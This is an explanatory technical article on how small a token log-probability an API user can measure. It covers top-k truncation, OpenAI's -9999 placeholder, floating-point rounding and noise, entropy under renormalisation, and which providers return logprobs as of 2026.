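# How small a token probability can be measured: limits from truncated API outputs and number formats

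## What is a token log-probability, and what limits how small a value can be seen?

A large language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol from the model's fixed vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries or more. At each step the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far, and a sampling procedure picks one. A token's log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of that probability.

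People who run a model on their own hardware can read the log-probability of every token. Outside users mostly reach models through an API, a programming interface that takes in a prompt and sends back an answer, and the provider decides what it returns. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, could return log-probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Nearly every token at a given position is very unlikely, so API users see almost none of the probabilities the model computes.

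### From logits to log-probabilities

The model's last layer outputs a raw score for each token, its logit. Logits can be positive or negative and don't add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Taking logarithms on both sides gives the log-softmax:

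ln p_i = z_i − ln Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a vocabulary had only three tokens, "yes", "no" and "fish", with logits of 4, 2 and −10.

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 4 | 54.598 | 0.881 | −0.127 |
| no | 2 | 7.389 | 0.119 | −2.127 |
| fish | −10 | 0.0000454 | 0.00000073 | −14.127 |

The exponentials sum to 61.987, whose logarithm is 4.127, so each logprob is the logit minus 4.127. Because this offset is the same for every token at a position, the gap between two tokens is the same on either scale ("fish" is 12 below "no" in both columns). Adding 100 to all three logits, or subtracting any other constant from them, would leave the probabilities unchanged. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) explains that programs commonly subtract the largest logit from every logit before exponentiating,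 because the exponential of even a modest number can be too large for the computer's number format.

Natural logarithms are measured in nats. A logprob of 0 means a probability of 1, and each tenfold drop in probability lowers the logprob by about 2.3 nats.

| Logprob (nats) | Probability | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.37 | 1 in 2.7 |
| −7 | 0.00091 | 1 in 1,100 |
| −14 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 1.2 million |
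| −28 | 6.9 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 in 1.4 trillion |
| −100 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1 in 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

Rounded percentages hide the differences between very small probabilities. In a worked example from OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a model sorts news headlines into categories. For one headline, the second most likely token has a logprob of −18.75, or a probability of about seven in a billion, which the output shows as "0.0%". A token ten thousand times less likely would also be shown as "0.0%".

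A whole sentence can easily have a probability this small, because the logprobs of successive tokens add up to the logprob of the sequence. Twenty ordinary tokens at −1.5 each give a sentence a logprob of −30.

### Why anyone wants the small values

Suppose a developer does not want a model to produce a certain token, which has a probability of one in a billion under an ordinary prompt. Adding a paragraph to the prompt raises that probability to one in a hundred. How strong was the paragraph's effect?

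The usual measure is the log-ratio, the token's logprob with the added text minus its logprob without it. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this difference to study how words in a context become more likely in the output. In the example, the logprob goes from −20.72 to −4.61, so the log-ratio is 16.12 nats, a ten-million-fold increase. If the token had started at one in a million and reached the same final probability, the log-ratio would be 9.21. If it had started at one in a trillion, it would be 23.03. The rise in plain probability is about one percentage point in all three cases. The difference between a ten-thousand-fold and a ten-billion-fold increase comes entirely from the tiny baseline, which is the number an outside user is least likely to get.

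A large log-ratio doesn't make a token likely, though. A token that goes from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ has gained 23 nats and will still almost never appear. *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) picks tokens by comparing their logprobs under a stronger and a weaker model, so a highly implausible token could get a high score. To prevent this, the method drops any token whose probability under the stronger model is too far below that of the top token. Anyone reporting a log-ratio should also give the two logprobs.

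Small probabilities also matter because deployed models process billions of queries a day, while evaluation sets hold only hundreds or thousands, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. If each query has a probability p of producing some bad output, the chance of at least one in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a billion queries, p = 10⁻⁹ gives a 63% chance and p = 10⁻¹² gives 0.1%. A test on a thousand queries would almost certainly produce no bad output in either case. Jones and colleagues instead measured, mostly from logprobs, how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, and extrapolated from the ten highest values. In their misuse forecasts, they used 900 queries to predict the risk from the worst of 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This extrapolation is impossible if the small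 probabilities are all recorded as zero.

Counting sampled outputs is a poor substitute for reading a logprob when the probability is very small. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that when a probability is far below one over the number of samples, the observed frequency is almost always zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. They study probabilities over randomly drawn inputs rather than over the next token after one fixed prompt, but the same sampling limit applies. To get reliable values between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, they had to run small models on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, for each kind of input. A logprob can give a probability that small from a single pass through the model, provided that it is returned and accurately reflects the model's probability.

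### Four different limits

A service may not return a token's log-probability, or may return a substitute value. The value may also have been rounded in the arithmetic, or may change when the same request is repeated. People often treat these four problems as one, saying something like "the API doesn't give small probabilities", but they have different causes and affect a log-ratio in different ways.

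A logprob is censored when the service leaves it out and the user knows only that it lies below some limit. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) gives the usual case, in which OpenAI and DeepSeek expose only the 20 most probable tokens. A missing token's logprob can be no higher than the lowest one on the list. Suppose that, in the example above, the lowest listed value under the ordinary prompt is −5.77, and the unwanted token is missing from that list but appears at −4.61 once the paragraph is added. The log-ratio is then at least 1.16 nats, which means the token became at least 3.2 times likelier, while the actual change was ten-million-fold. Censoring of the baseline turns the log-ratio into a lower bound, often a very weak one. If the token is missing under both prompts, there is no bound in either direction.

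Placeholders are worse in practice because they look like data. OpenAI's *Chat* reference page gives −9999.0 as the logprob of any generated token outside the top 20, to signify "that the token is very unlikely". In March 2025 a user of OpenAI's developer forum posted a token-by-token listing of a short poem in the thread *Logprob Value of -9999 in API Responses*. At one position the model had generated the ordinary word "are", with a logprob of −9999, while the twentieth token on the list had a logprob of −5.77. This implies only that "are" had a probability of at most 0.3%. Read literally, −9999 would mean a probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁴³, and the word would never have appeared. In a log-ratio, the placeholder produces a huge and meaningless number. For example, −4.61 minus −9999 is 9,994 nats. One such value among a thousand prompts shifts the average log-ratio by about ten nats, which is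 not an absurd result, so someone who looks only at the average may not notice the error.

Rounding happens earlier, inside the computation. Computers store most real numbers in a floating-point format, which is scientific notation in base two with a fixed number of bits. The exponent bits determine how large or how close to zero a number can get. The significand bits hold the leading digits and so set the spacing between neighbouring numbers, which grows with the size of the number. In a decimal format with three significant digits, for example, the next number after 1.23 is 1.24, but the next after 123 is 124.

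The number formats that matter for language models are fp32, fp16 and bf16. The 32-bit format, fp32, has 8 exponent bits and 24 significant bits. The other two are 16-bit formats: fp16 has 5 exponent bits and 11 significant bits, and bf16 has 8 of each. (One significant bit is always 1, so it isn't stored, which leaves room for the sign bit.) So bf16 covers nearly the same range as fp32 but far more coarsely. Just above 1, neighbouring numbers are 0.0078 apart in bf16 and 0.00000012 apart in fp32.

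A number format's range and spacing can both cause problems for small probabilities. If a program stores the probability itself, the problem is the range. The smallest positive number in fp16 is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, according to Blanchard and colleagues' table of format limits, so a probability of one in a billion becomes exactly zero. Its logarithm is then minus infinity, and the log-ratio is infinite, or undefined if both values are zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) addresses the same problem in scores for grading estimates of rare events, where any score containing a logarithm or reciprocal of the estimate fails when the estimate is zero. The paper's score includes a small added constant that keeps the penalty finite. This works for grading, but adding a constant to a zero baseline before taking a log-ratio makes the result depend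 mostly on the constant.

If the program stores the logprob instead, range is not a problem, since fp16 holds −20.72 to within a hundredth. The remaining limit is the spacing between values. In the forum listing, the values at any one position differ by multiples of 0.125, apart from a stray final digit, as expected if the logits were on a coarse grid before the softmax. Rounding to that grid moves each logit by at most 0.0625, and the log of the normalising sum can be off by the same amount. Each logprob can therefore be off by 0.125, and the log-ratio between two prompts by a quarter of a nat, or a factor of 1.28. That error hardly matters for a ten-million-fold effect, but it is too large for someone trying to show that a prompt made a token 10% likelier.

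Noise is the variation between identical requests. It comes partly from rounding, because the result of rounded addition depends on the order of the terms. In bf16 the numbers just above 256 are 2 apart, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and so does adding another 1. Adding the two 1s together first gives 258. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces differences between runs to this effect, with larger rounding errors in the 16-bit formats than in fp32. A provider processes many users' requests together, and the mix of requests affects how the hardware does the sums. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that each token's logprob fluctuated around an average.

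A small probability can look stable across repeated runs even when its logprob varies. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times on several open models and found that probabilities in the middle range moved noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 barely moved. The logits, however, varied by similar amounts whatever the probability. The softmax explains the difference. If a token's logit shifts by a small amount d while the others stay fixed, its probability changes by about p(1 − p)d and its logprob by about (1 − p)d. With d = 0.1, a token at 0.5 moves by about 0.025 in probability and 0.05 in logprob, while a token at one in a billion moves by only about one in ten billion in probability but 0.1 in logprob. A log-ratio picks up this variation from both of its terms, so it differs between requests, though averaging over repeated requests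 reduces the scatter.

Rounding and noise enter the numbers before the service cuts the list and fills in placeholders, so they remain even when a user recovers a missing token. A logit bias, an API setting that adds a chosen amount to one token's logit, can push such a token onto the list, but the returned logprob is still rounded and will still vary from one request to the next.

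## How small a probability can a top-k list show?

A token missing from a top-k list (the k most likely tokens and their logprobs) can't be more likely than the last listed one, whose logprob is the list cut-off. It also can't have more probability than the listed tokens leave over. If p_k is the probability of the last listed token and S is the sum of all k listed probabilities, an unlisted token u must satisfy

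p_u ≤ min(p_k, 1 − S)

An unlisted token u can have a probability p_u of at most 1/(k + 1), which is 0.167 for k = 5 and 0.048 for k = 20. Each of the k listed tokens is at least as likely as u, so these k + 1 tokens have a total probability of at least (k + 1)p_u, which can't exceed 1. For k = 20, u could reach 0.048 only if 21 tokens were equally likely and all others had a probability of zero, so the actual limit is usually far lower.

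The list gives no lower limit above zero for an unlisted token's probability. The unlisted tokens share the leftover probability, 1 − S, where S is the sum of the listed probabilities, and any one of them may have almost none of it.

The cut-off, p_k, is usually the tighter of the two upper limits, because thousands of tokens in a real vocabulary share the leftover probability, which is normally larger than p_k. But in the earlier example with only "yes", "no" and "fish", the leftover from a top-2 list is 0.00000073, exactly the probability of "fish". A very small leftover is also hard to compute, because it is the difference between two nearly equal numbers. In the poem listing from the forum thread *Logprob Value of -9999 in API Responses*, the first token has a logprob of 0.000000, or 100%, so with the 19 tokens after it the listed probabilities add up to slightly more than 1.

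### The cut-off moves with the position

That listing covers 20 positions of a poem that begins "Beneath the ancient oaks, where time stands still". The user requested the top 20 tokens at each position. Four of the positions show how much the cut-off can vary.

| Token generated | Most likely token | Logprob of 20th token | Probability of 20th token | Probability outside the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
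| stands | stands (27%) | −4.92 | 7 in 1,000 | 12% |
| ancient | silver (51%) | −6.05 | 2 in 1,000 | 4% |
| B | In (65%) | −9.18 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| ath | ath (about 100%) | −30.25 | 7 in 10¹⁴ | below 0.000002% |

After "where time", many verbs would make sense, and 20 tokens don't come close to covering them. After "Bene", the model is almost certain that "ath" comes next. The other tokens share so little probability that even the second on the list, "volent", stands at −23.4. The more certain the model is, the deeper the list reaches. (The last figure in the table is an upper limit, which assumes that each of about 200,000 unlisted tokens is as likely as the 20th.)

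The median cut-off over the 20 positions is a log probability of about −9.9, or 1 in 20,000. A token with a probability of one in a million at every position would appear on only 6 of the 20 lists. The smallest probability a top-20 list can show therefore varies by position. A report that a token was missing is hard to interpret without the cut-off at that position, since "missing" could mean below 7 in 1,000 or below 7 in 10¹⁴.

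### Visible values are a biased sample

A token can appear on the top-k list because it is fairly likely, or because the model assigns another token so much probability that very unlikely tokens fill the remaining places. Averaging only the visible values is therefore misleading.

Suppose a token's logprobs under four prompts are −4, −8, −12 and −16, and the cut-off is −9 each time. Only the first two values are visible, and they average −6, while the true average is −10. A researcher then adds an instruction that raises the token's logprob by 1 under every prompt. The instruction also makes the model much more certain of some other token, which lowers the cut-off to −20. All four values, −3, −7, −11 and −15, are now visible, and they average −9. The visible average has fallen by 3 nats even though the token has become more likely under every prompt.

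Comparing only the prompts where the token is visible both times would give the right answer here, a rise of 1 nat, but only because the instruction has the same effect on every prompt. If it mostly affected prompts where the token started out very unlikely, this comparison would leave those prompts out.

### How much probability lies outside real lists

Published figures for the probability left outside the top 20 tokens range from about 0.02% to 18%, depending on the model and the text. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) reports that, across 12 models, the most likely token held 57–65% of the probability on average, the top 5 held 88–98% and the top 20 held 95–99.7%. *Beyond Parallel Blindness* (2026) reports an average of 0.022% outside the list for 120 positions read from a frontier model's API. The largest figure, an average of 17.6%, is for a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3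 trained further on maths problems.

An average can hide a lot of variation between positions. Sneiderman (2026), in *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, ran four models on his own hardware with software that returns up to about 99,000 logprobs per position. He then cut the lists to lengths from one token upwards and recomputed the results. On multiple-choice questions, calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence in its answers and how often they are right) was the same with 5 tokens as with 99,000.

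He also generated 140 open-ended texts with 1,000 logprobs per position. At k = 20, about one token in five had more than 1% of the probability outside the list. At every list length, the leftover probability was around 100 times larger than on multiple-choice questions. The documentation of his tool *logprobe* includes individual examples. A 150-token creative text by GPT-4o-mini had an average leftover of 1.15% at k = 20, while a factual answer had 0.10% at k = 5. For GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, the leftover was 30% at k = 5, measured over only nine positions.

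The multiple-choice result is solid for what it measures. Sneiderman used an equivalence test, which requires the researcher to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then show that the actual difference is smaller. (An ordinary significance test may find no difference simply because it had too little data.) *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* also reports an equivalence test, with a margin of 0.02, in which truncation changed the calibration error by at most 0.00006. The paper explains that truncation can't change the confidence score by more than the probability of the missing answer tokens.

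Even a long top-k list can omit some of the answer letters. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) requested 200 logprobs per question. The list included every valid letter for 78.6% of questions on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, and 84.0% on the science benchmark ARC-Challenge. The missing letters had very little probability, so they hardly affected the confidence scores. But someone studying how a prompt affects an unlikely wrong answer would have no baseline for many of the questions, even with a list ten times as long as usual.

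### What a list leaves undetermined

In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) work out how much uncertainty a list leaves about the model's whole distribution. They consider all the distributions consistent with the list, called the identified set, and measure the set's size by the total variation distance between its two most different members. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all tokens, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no tokens in common.

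Their main formula assumes that the service returns raw logits for the top K tokens. The user then knows how the listed tokens compare with each other but not how much probability they have in total. The size of the identified set is

U_K = (V − K) exp(τ) / (Z_A + (V − K) exp(τ))

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, τ is the lowest listed logit and Z_A is the sum of the exponentials of the listed logits. The exponential of each unlisted logit is somewhere between 0 and exp(τ). At one extreme they are all practically zero and the listed tokens have all the probability. At the other they are all exp(τ), and the unlisted tokens have a share of U_K.

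Suppose a top-2 list shows logits of 4 and 2, from a vocabulary of 12 tokens. The exponentials are 54.60 and 7.39, so their sum Z_A is 61.99. Each of the ten unlisted tokens has a logit of at most 2, so together they add at most 10 × 7.39 = 73.9. U_K is 73.9 / (61.99 + 73.9) = 0.54, so the unlisted tokens may have anything from 0 to 54% of the probability.

If the service returns logprobs instead, most of this uncertainty disappears. Suppose they are −0.2 and −2.2, which are the same distance apart as the logits. The listed probabilities are then 0.82 and 0.11, which leaves 0.07. Only the way the ten tokens divide this 0.07 remains unknown. Two candidate distributions differ most, by a distance of 0.07, when they give it to entirely different tokens. Nie and colleagues prove that with logprobs, the size of the identified set equals the leftover probability if the vocabulary is large enough,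 as real ones are.

The difference is also large in practice. For the small Qwen3 model mentioned above, Nie and colleagues found an average U_K of 0.908 at K = 20 over 3,200 positions. The paper emphasises this figure, which is a worst case for raw logits. The relevant figure for a service that returns logprobs is the leftover, which averaged 0.176.

Neither number is much help in estimating the probability of one very unlikely token. If an unlisted token's probability were 10⁻¹⁵ instead of 10⁻⁵, the total variation distance would change by only about 10⁻⁵, but the token's logprob would be 23 nats lower. The formula was made to measure how well someone could copy a model's distribution from its API.

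Knowing more about the model can narrow the range. If a provider built its model by further training an open one, a user can compute the open model's logits and assume that training raised no unlisted logit by more than ρ. A token that was far below the cut-off in the open model would then have a much lower upper limit. Assuming ρ = 1 reduces the average U_K in the Qwen3 test from 0.908 to 0.492. But when Nie and colleagues checked the assumption against the full logits, which a user with only the list can't do, even ρ = 5 was too small at 21% of positions.

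In principle, a long enough list would determine every missing logprob exactly. A model computes its logits by multiplying an internal vector of d numbers by a fixed output matrix, so the logits can't all vary independently. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) show in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* that someone who knows the matrix needs d + 1 logprobs to recover the full distribution, and they confirmed on seven open models that this many is enough. In those models, d ranged from 2,048 to 8,192, so a list of 20 is at least a hundred times too short. Outside users of a closed model also don't have the matrix.

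### Renormalising does not restore the missing probability

Many analyses divide the listed probabilities by their sum, S, so that they add up to 1. This gives the unlisted tokens' probability to the listed ones. Every listed logprob rises by −ln S, and every unlisted token gets a probability of zero.

Renormalising also changes the log-ratio between a listed token's probabilities under two prompts. If the leftover probability is 20% under the ordinary prompt and 1% once some text is added, renormalising lowers the log-ratio of the token's probability with the added text to its probability without it by ln(0.99/0.80), or 0.21 nats. A user whose logprobs are already normalised can avoid this error by leaving the listed values unchanged and reporting the leftover separately.

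Entropy is where people renormalise most often. The entropy of a distribution, −Σ p ln p, measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and it depends on all the tokens. Meng, Zhao and Run (2026), in *AdaKP*, split it exactly into the part a list shows and the part it doesn't. If ε is the leftover,

H = H₂(ε) + (1 − ε) H_list + ε H_rest

H_list is the entropy of the renormalised list, H_rest is the entropy of the unlisted tokens renormalised among themselves, and H₂(ε) is the entropy of the choice between the two groups. Renormalising the list keeps only H_list.

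The *logprobe* documentation gives an example list of five greetings with logprobs of −0.5, −2.0, −3.5, −4.1 and −4.8. Their probabilities add up to 79.7%, leaving 20.3% for tokens not on the list. The table shows the entropy under different treatments of that remainder.

| Treatment of the leftover 20.3% | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Renormalise the five listed tokens | 0.76 |
| Add up −p ln p for the listed tokens only | 0.79 |
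| Count the leftover as one extra token | 1.11 |
| Divide it among as few tokens as the cut-off allows (25) | 1.76 |
| Divide it evenly among 100,000 tokens | 3.45 |

*Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025), which uses entropy to find errors in scanned text, counts the leftover probability as one extra token. This gives a better estimate than renormalising, but it is still too low here. A single token with the leftover 20.3% would have been second on the list, so the leftover must be split among more than one token. The true entropy must be at least 1.76, more than twice the renormalised value.

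For a true top-k list, the renormalised entropy is never too high, whatever the leftover probability, because removing the least likely tokens and scaling up the rest always makes a distribution more concentrated. Meng and colleagues prove that the renormalised entropy is never too high when the leftover probability is at most 1/k, and warn that it can be too high otherwise. Their example is a list of equally likely tokens with one much more likely token missing, which can't be a true top-k list. The warning applies when the kept tokens are not the most likely ones, as with a fixed set of candidate answers. A difference in entropy between two prompts can be wrong in either direction, because each term has its own error.

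The error from truncation often has little effect on sorting answers into likely right and likely wrong. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) recomputed its entropy measures for one model from the full vocabulary instead of the top 20 tokens. Its score for telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, typically changed by about 0.002.

### Scores for candidate answers

When a model chooses between a few answers, researchers often divide each answer token's probability by the total for all the answers. This can hide a change in that total, as an example from Khanbayov and Kurban shows. They use a vocabulary of twelve tokens and keep four, which could be the letters A to D. In one distribution, the four have probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08, and the other eight tokens total 0.20. In another, each of the four has half its earlier probability, and the other eight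 total 0.60. Renormalising the four gives 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 in both cases. A prompt that moved the model from the first distribution to the second would halve every answer's probability without changing the renormalised scores.

The same gap appears when one model learns from another's renormalised lists. Khanbayov and Kurban trained a small Llama model to match a larger one's probabilities for its top 256 tokens, renormalising both models' probabilities over those tokens and using no other training signal. The larger model had 2.2% of its probability outside those tokens. The small one ended up with 7.8%, compared with 4.7% for a copy trained on the full vocabulary. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) shows that if only the larger model's probabilities are renormalised, the small model instead becomes overconfident in the listed tokens, because it learns their scaled-up probabilities.

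An answer token missing from the list must be assigned a probability before a score can include it. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which compares models' answers to survey questions with those of the public, assigns a missing answer the smaller of the leftover probability and the last listed probability. This is the upper limit derived at the start of this section. If only one answer is missing, its renormalised score is also an upper limit, but if two or more are missing, it may not be, because overestimating one missing answer lowers the scores of the others.

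*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) asks models for ratings and gives any digit missing from the top 20 the lowest listed logprob. The paper also tested giving missing digits practically zero probability, which changed its two summary measures by less than 0.004, even for the most affected model. For yes-or-no verdicts, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) found that both words were missing from the top 20 in at most 7 of 4,883 cases.

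These checks support filling in values when the result is an average over probabilities, but not when it is a log-ratio, because the logarithm of zero is infinitely far below −6.05, the cut-off in the "ancient" list.

*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) adds up the probability of the valid answers in each top-5 list. When an analysis needs the full distribution, the paper leaves out cases where this total is below 0.90 instead of filling in the missing values. This rule is sensible for distributions over answers, but it doesn't help with rare tokens, since a list can hold 99.99% of the probability and still omit the token of interest.

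## What do services return, and what do they put in place of missing values?

The large commercial services return lists of at most 20 tokens, and by late 2026 several of their newest models returned no logprobs at all. In the table below, DeepInfra is a company that hosts open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), and vLLM is free software for running them on your own machines. "Reasoning effort" is OpenAI's setting for how much hidden reasoning a model writes before it answers.

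| Provider and models | Logprobs? | Largest k | Conditions | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes | 20 | Reasoning effort "none" | Nov 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | – | "None" is not an option | Nov 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra | Unclear | – | – | Nov 2026 |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, with interruptions | 20 | Not in the newer Interactions API | Aug 2026 |
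| Google: Gemini 3.x | No | – | – | Aug 2026 |
| Google: Gemini 4 | Unclear | – | – | – |
| Anthropic: Claude | No | – | – | 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Yes | 20 | – | 2025 |
| DeepInfra | Yes | 20 | – | Undated |
| vLLM on one's own machines | Yes | Whole vocabulary | 20 unless the operator raises the limit | Undated |

### Models that stopped returning logprobs

A request to OpenAI can ask for up to 20 tokens per position, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its Chat Completions interface. The service sometimes returns fewer, and support varies by model. For current models, OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the settings that request logprobs unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so they return no logprobs. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) also lists logprobs as unsupported for GPT-6 Astra in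 its entry of 3 September. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", as do the older GPT-5.6 models, which an October version of OpenAI's guide also covers.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It is unclear whether this model supports logprobs, but it probably doesn't, since GPT-6 Astra doesn't. The sample response on the reference page has an empty logprob field, but the sample request didn't ask for logprobs, so the field would be empty either way.

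Turning reasoning off also changes what a logprob measures. With reasoning on, the probability of the answer's first token depends on hidden text that differs from run to run. The token's overall probability is an average over all the hidden texts the model might have written, and no single logprob gives that average. With reasoning off, there is only one distribution to read, but many users never choose that mode, since GPT-6.1 Terra's default effort is "medium".

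Google introduced logprobs on its Vertex AI platform and withdrew them for Gemini 3.X models about a year later. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced the feature in July 2025, with 1 to 20 alternatives per position, and demonstrated it on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users of two Gemini 3 preview models later reported that code that had worked until that day now produced an error. In August 2026 another user, J_Kvt, asked Google in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug or a decision. The reply was that it was "WAI" ("working as intended") and that 3.X models no longer return logprobs, which leaves open whether Gemini 4 models do.

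Even the older Gemini models have been unreliable in returning logprobs. J_Kvt found that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them, but in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* a user reports that a request to the same model failed a day after it had worked. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user hit a daily limit on requests with logprobs after three calls. According to *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, Google's newer Interactions API has no fields for requesting them. Anyone measuring a log-ratio should therefore collect the logprobs under both prompts in the same session and save the full responses, because logprobs for the second prompt may be unavailable a week later.

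Anthropic has never provided logprobs, according to an O'Reilly article, and that policy hasn't changed. The article's claims that Google returns 20 tokens and that OpenAI returns none for GPT-5 models are out of date. The author gives the likely reason for withholding logprobs as distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate an existing one. The new model learns more from each example if it comes with probabilities. The author accepts that the risk is real but argues that providers should still return at least the top 20, because developers need to know how confident a model is.

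Open-weight models are the main alternative. DeepInfra's *Log Probabilities* describes an OpenAI-compatible interface that returns 1 to 20 alternative tokens, while the examples for the company's own interface show only the generated token's logprob. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) also gives a limit of 20 for DeepSeek.

The sample response in DeepInfra's documentation can't be real output. It gives "Hello" a logprob of −0.0023, "Hi" −1.42 and "Hey" −3.87, and the three probabilities add up to 1.26. Adding up the listed probabilities is a quick test for any service, because a total above 1 by more than rounding error means the numbers are not logprobs from a single distribution.

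### Requests that succeed and return nothing

An outright refusal does little harm, because the user notices it. It is worse when the service accepts a request for logprobs but returns the text without them.

In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a March 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested several models through the Responses API, the newer of OpenAI's two main interfaces. To get logprobs from this API, a user must list them among the extra items to include, and can separately set how many alternative tokens to return. When one tester set only the number of alternatives, requests to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4 succeeded but returned no logprobs. With both settings and one alternative, all four models returned logprobs. With two or more alternatives (the tester tried up to five), only GPT-5.1 worked, and the others produced a server error.

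Another user in the thread left the number of alternatives unset and got a logprob for each generated token, but the list of alternatives was empty. GPT-5.4 later began to return 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4-mini still failed. Reasoning was off in all these cases, so a request may not work even if the table above lists the model.

Other settings can also prevent a service from returning logprobs. In January 2026, a user reported on OpenAI's developer forum that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 returned empty logprobs when using Structured Outputs, a feature that forces the answer into a format the developer specifies. A list may also be empty because the request didn't ask for logprobs, as in the sample response in Cloudflare's *GPT-5.6 Sol*.

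An empty list has no cut-off and gives no information about a token. A program that looks up a token in an empty list may still record it as "not in the top 20", which is a censored value with the list cut-off as its upper limit. The program should check the length of the list first and record the value as missing if the list is empty.

### −9999.0 is a label

OpenAI's placeholder for a generated token outside the top 20, −9999, distorts results most when someone adds up logprobs to score a whole text. In the poem from the forum thread *Logprob Value of -9999 in API Responses*, one of the first 20 tokens, "are", has the placeholder. The other 19 logprobs add up to −21.05, and including the placeholder changes the total to −10,020.05.

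| Treatment of "are" | Logprob of the sequence | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as −9999.0 | −10,020.05 | −501.0 |
| Leave it out | −21.05 | −1.11 |
| Use the list cut-off, −5.77 | at most −26.82 | at most −1.34 |

Only the last row is correct, and it is a limit rather than a measurement. Leaving the token out makes the text seem more predictable than it was, because the placeholder appears only where the model picked an unlikely token. A program should test for −9999.0 before doing any arithmetic, replace it with the cut-off at that position, and mark the result as an upper limit.

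Placeholders are also common enough to matter in ordinary text. If the service samples from the model's unaltered distribution, the chance of drawing an unlisted token equals the probability left over after the listed tokens. At the position where "are" appeared, the 20 listed tokens had 94.5% of the probability, so about one draw in 18 would produce an unlisted token. A 150-token creative text with an average leftover of 1.15%, like the one in the *logprobe* documentation, should contain one or two placeholders.

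The documentation for OpenAI's Java library repeats the rule for tokens outside the top 20 in *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*. The rule is out of place there because that class describes the entries of the top-20 list.

The label "very unlikely" can also be wrong. Another user in *Logprob Value of -9999 in API Responses* saw −9999.0 on many tokens from two versions of GPT-4o, starting on 18 March 2025. Some were punctuation in JSON, a text format for structured data. The user's example is a closing quotation mark and colon, returned with an empty list of alternatives. In JSON a colon always follows the name of a field, so this token is highly predictable and the label is almost certainly wrong. The placeholder probably stood for data that the service had failed to supply. When −9999.0 comes with an empty list, it is safest to treat the logprob as missing and not infer an upper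 limit from it.

Some users add placeholders of their own. In the vLLM forum thread *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, a user asked how to get the logprob of a token outside the list. The forum's support bot suggested a longer list or, failing that, a default such as −100 or −9999.0. In the earlier example, where the other logprob was −4.61, a default of −100 would give a log-ratio of 95 nats. That ratio is as meaningless as the one from −9999.0 but looks more believable. Once such a default is in a data file, nobody can tell it from a value the service returned.

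vLLM offers a better answer to the question. It can return logprobs for the tokens of the prompt as well as for the output, and these include each token that is actually there, however unlikely. A user can therefore add the token of interest to the end of the prompt and read its logprob directly. The extra cost is small: as vLLM's guide explains, the software has to process the whole prompt again instead of reusing stored results. OpenAI's chat interface returns logprobs only for output tokens, so this doesn't work there.

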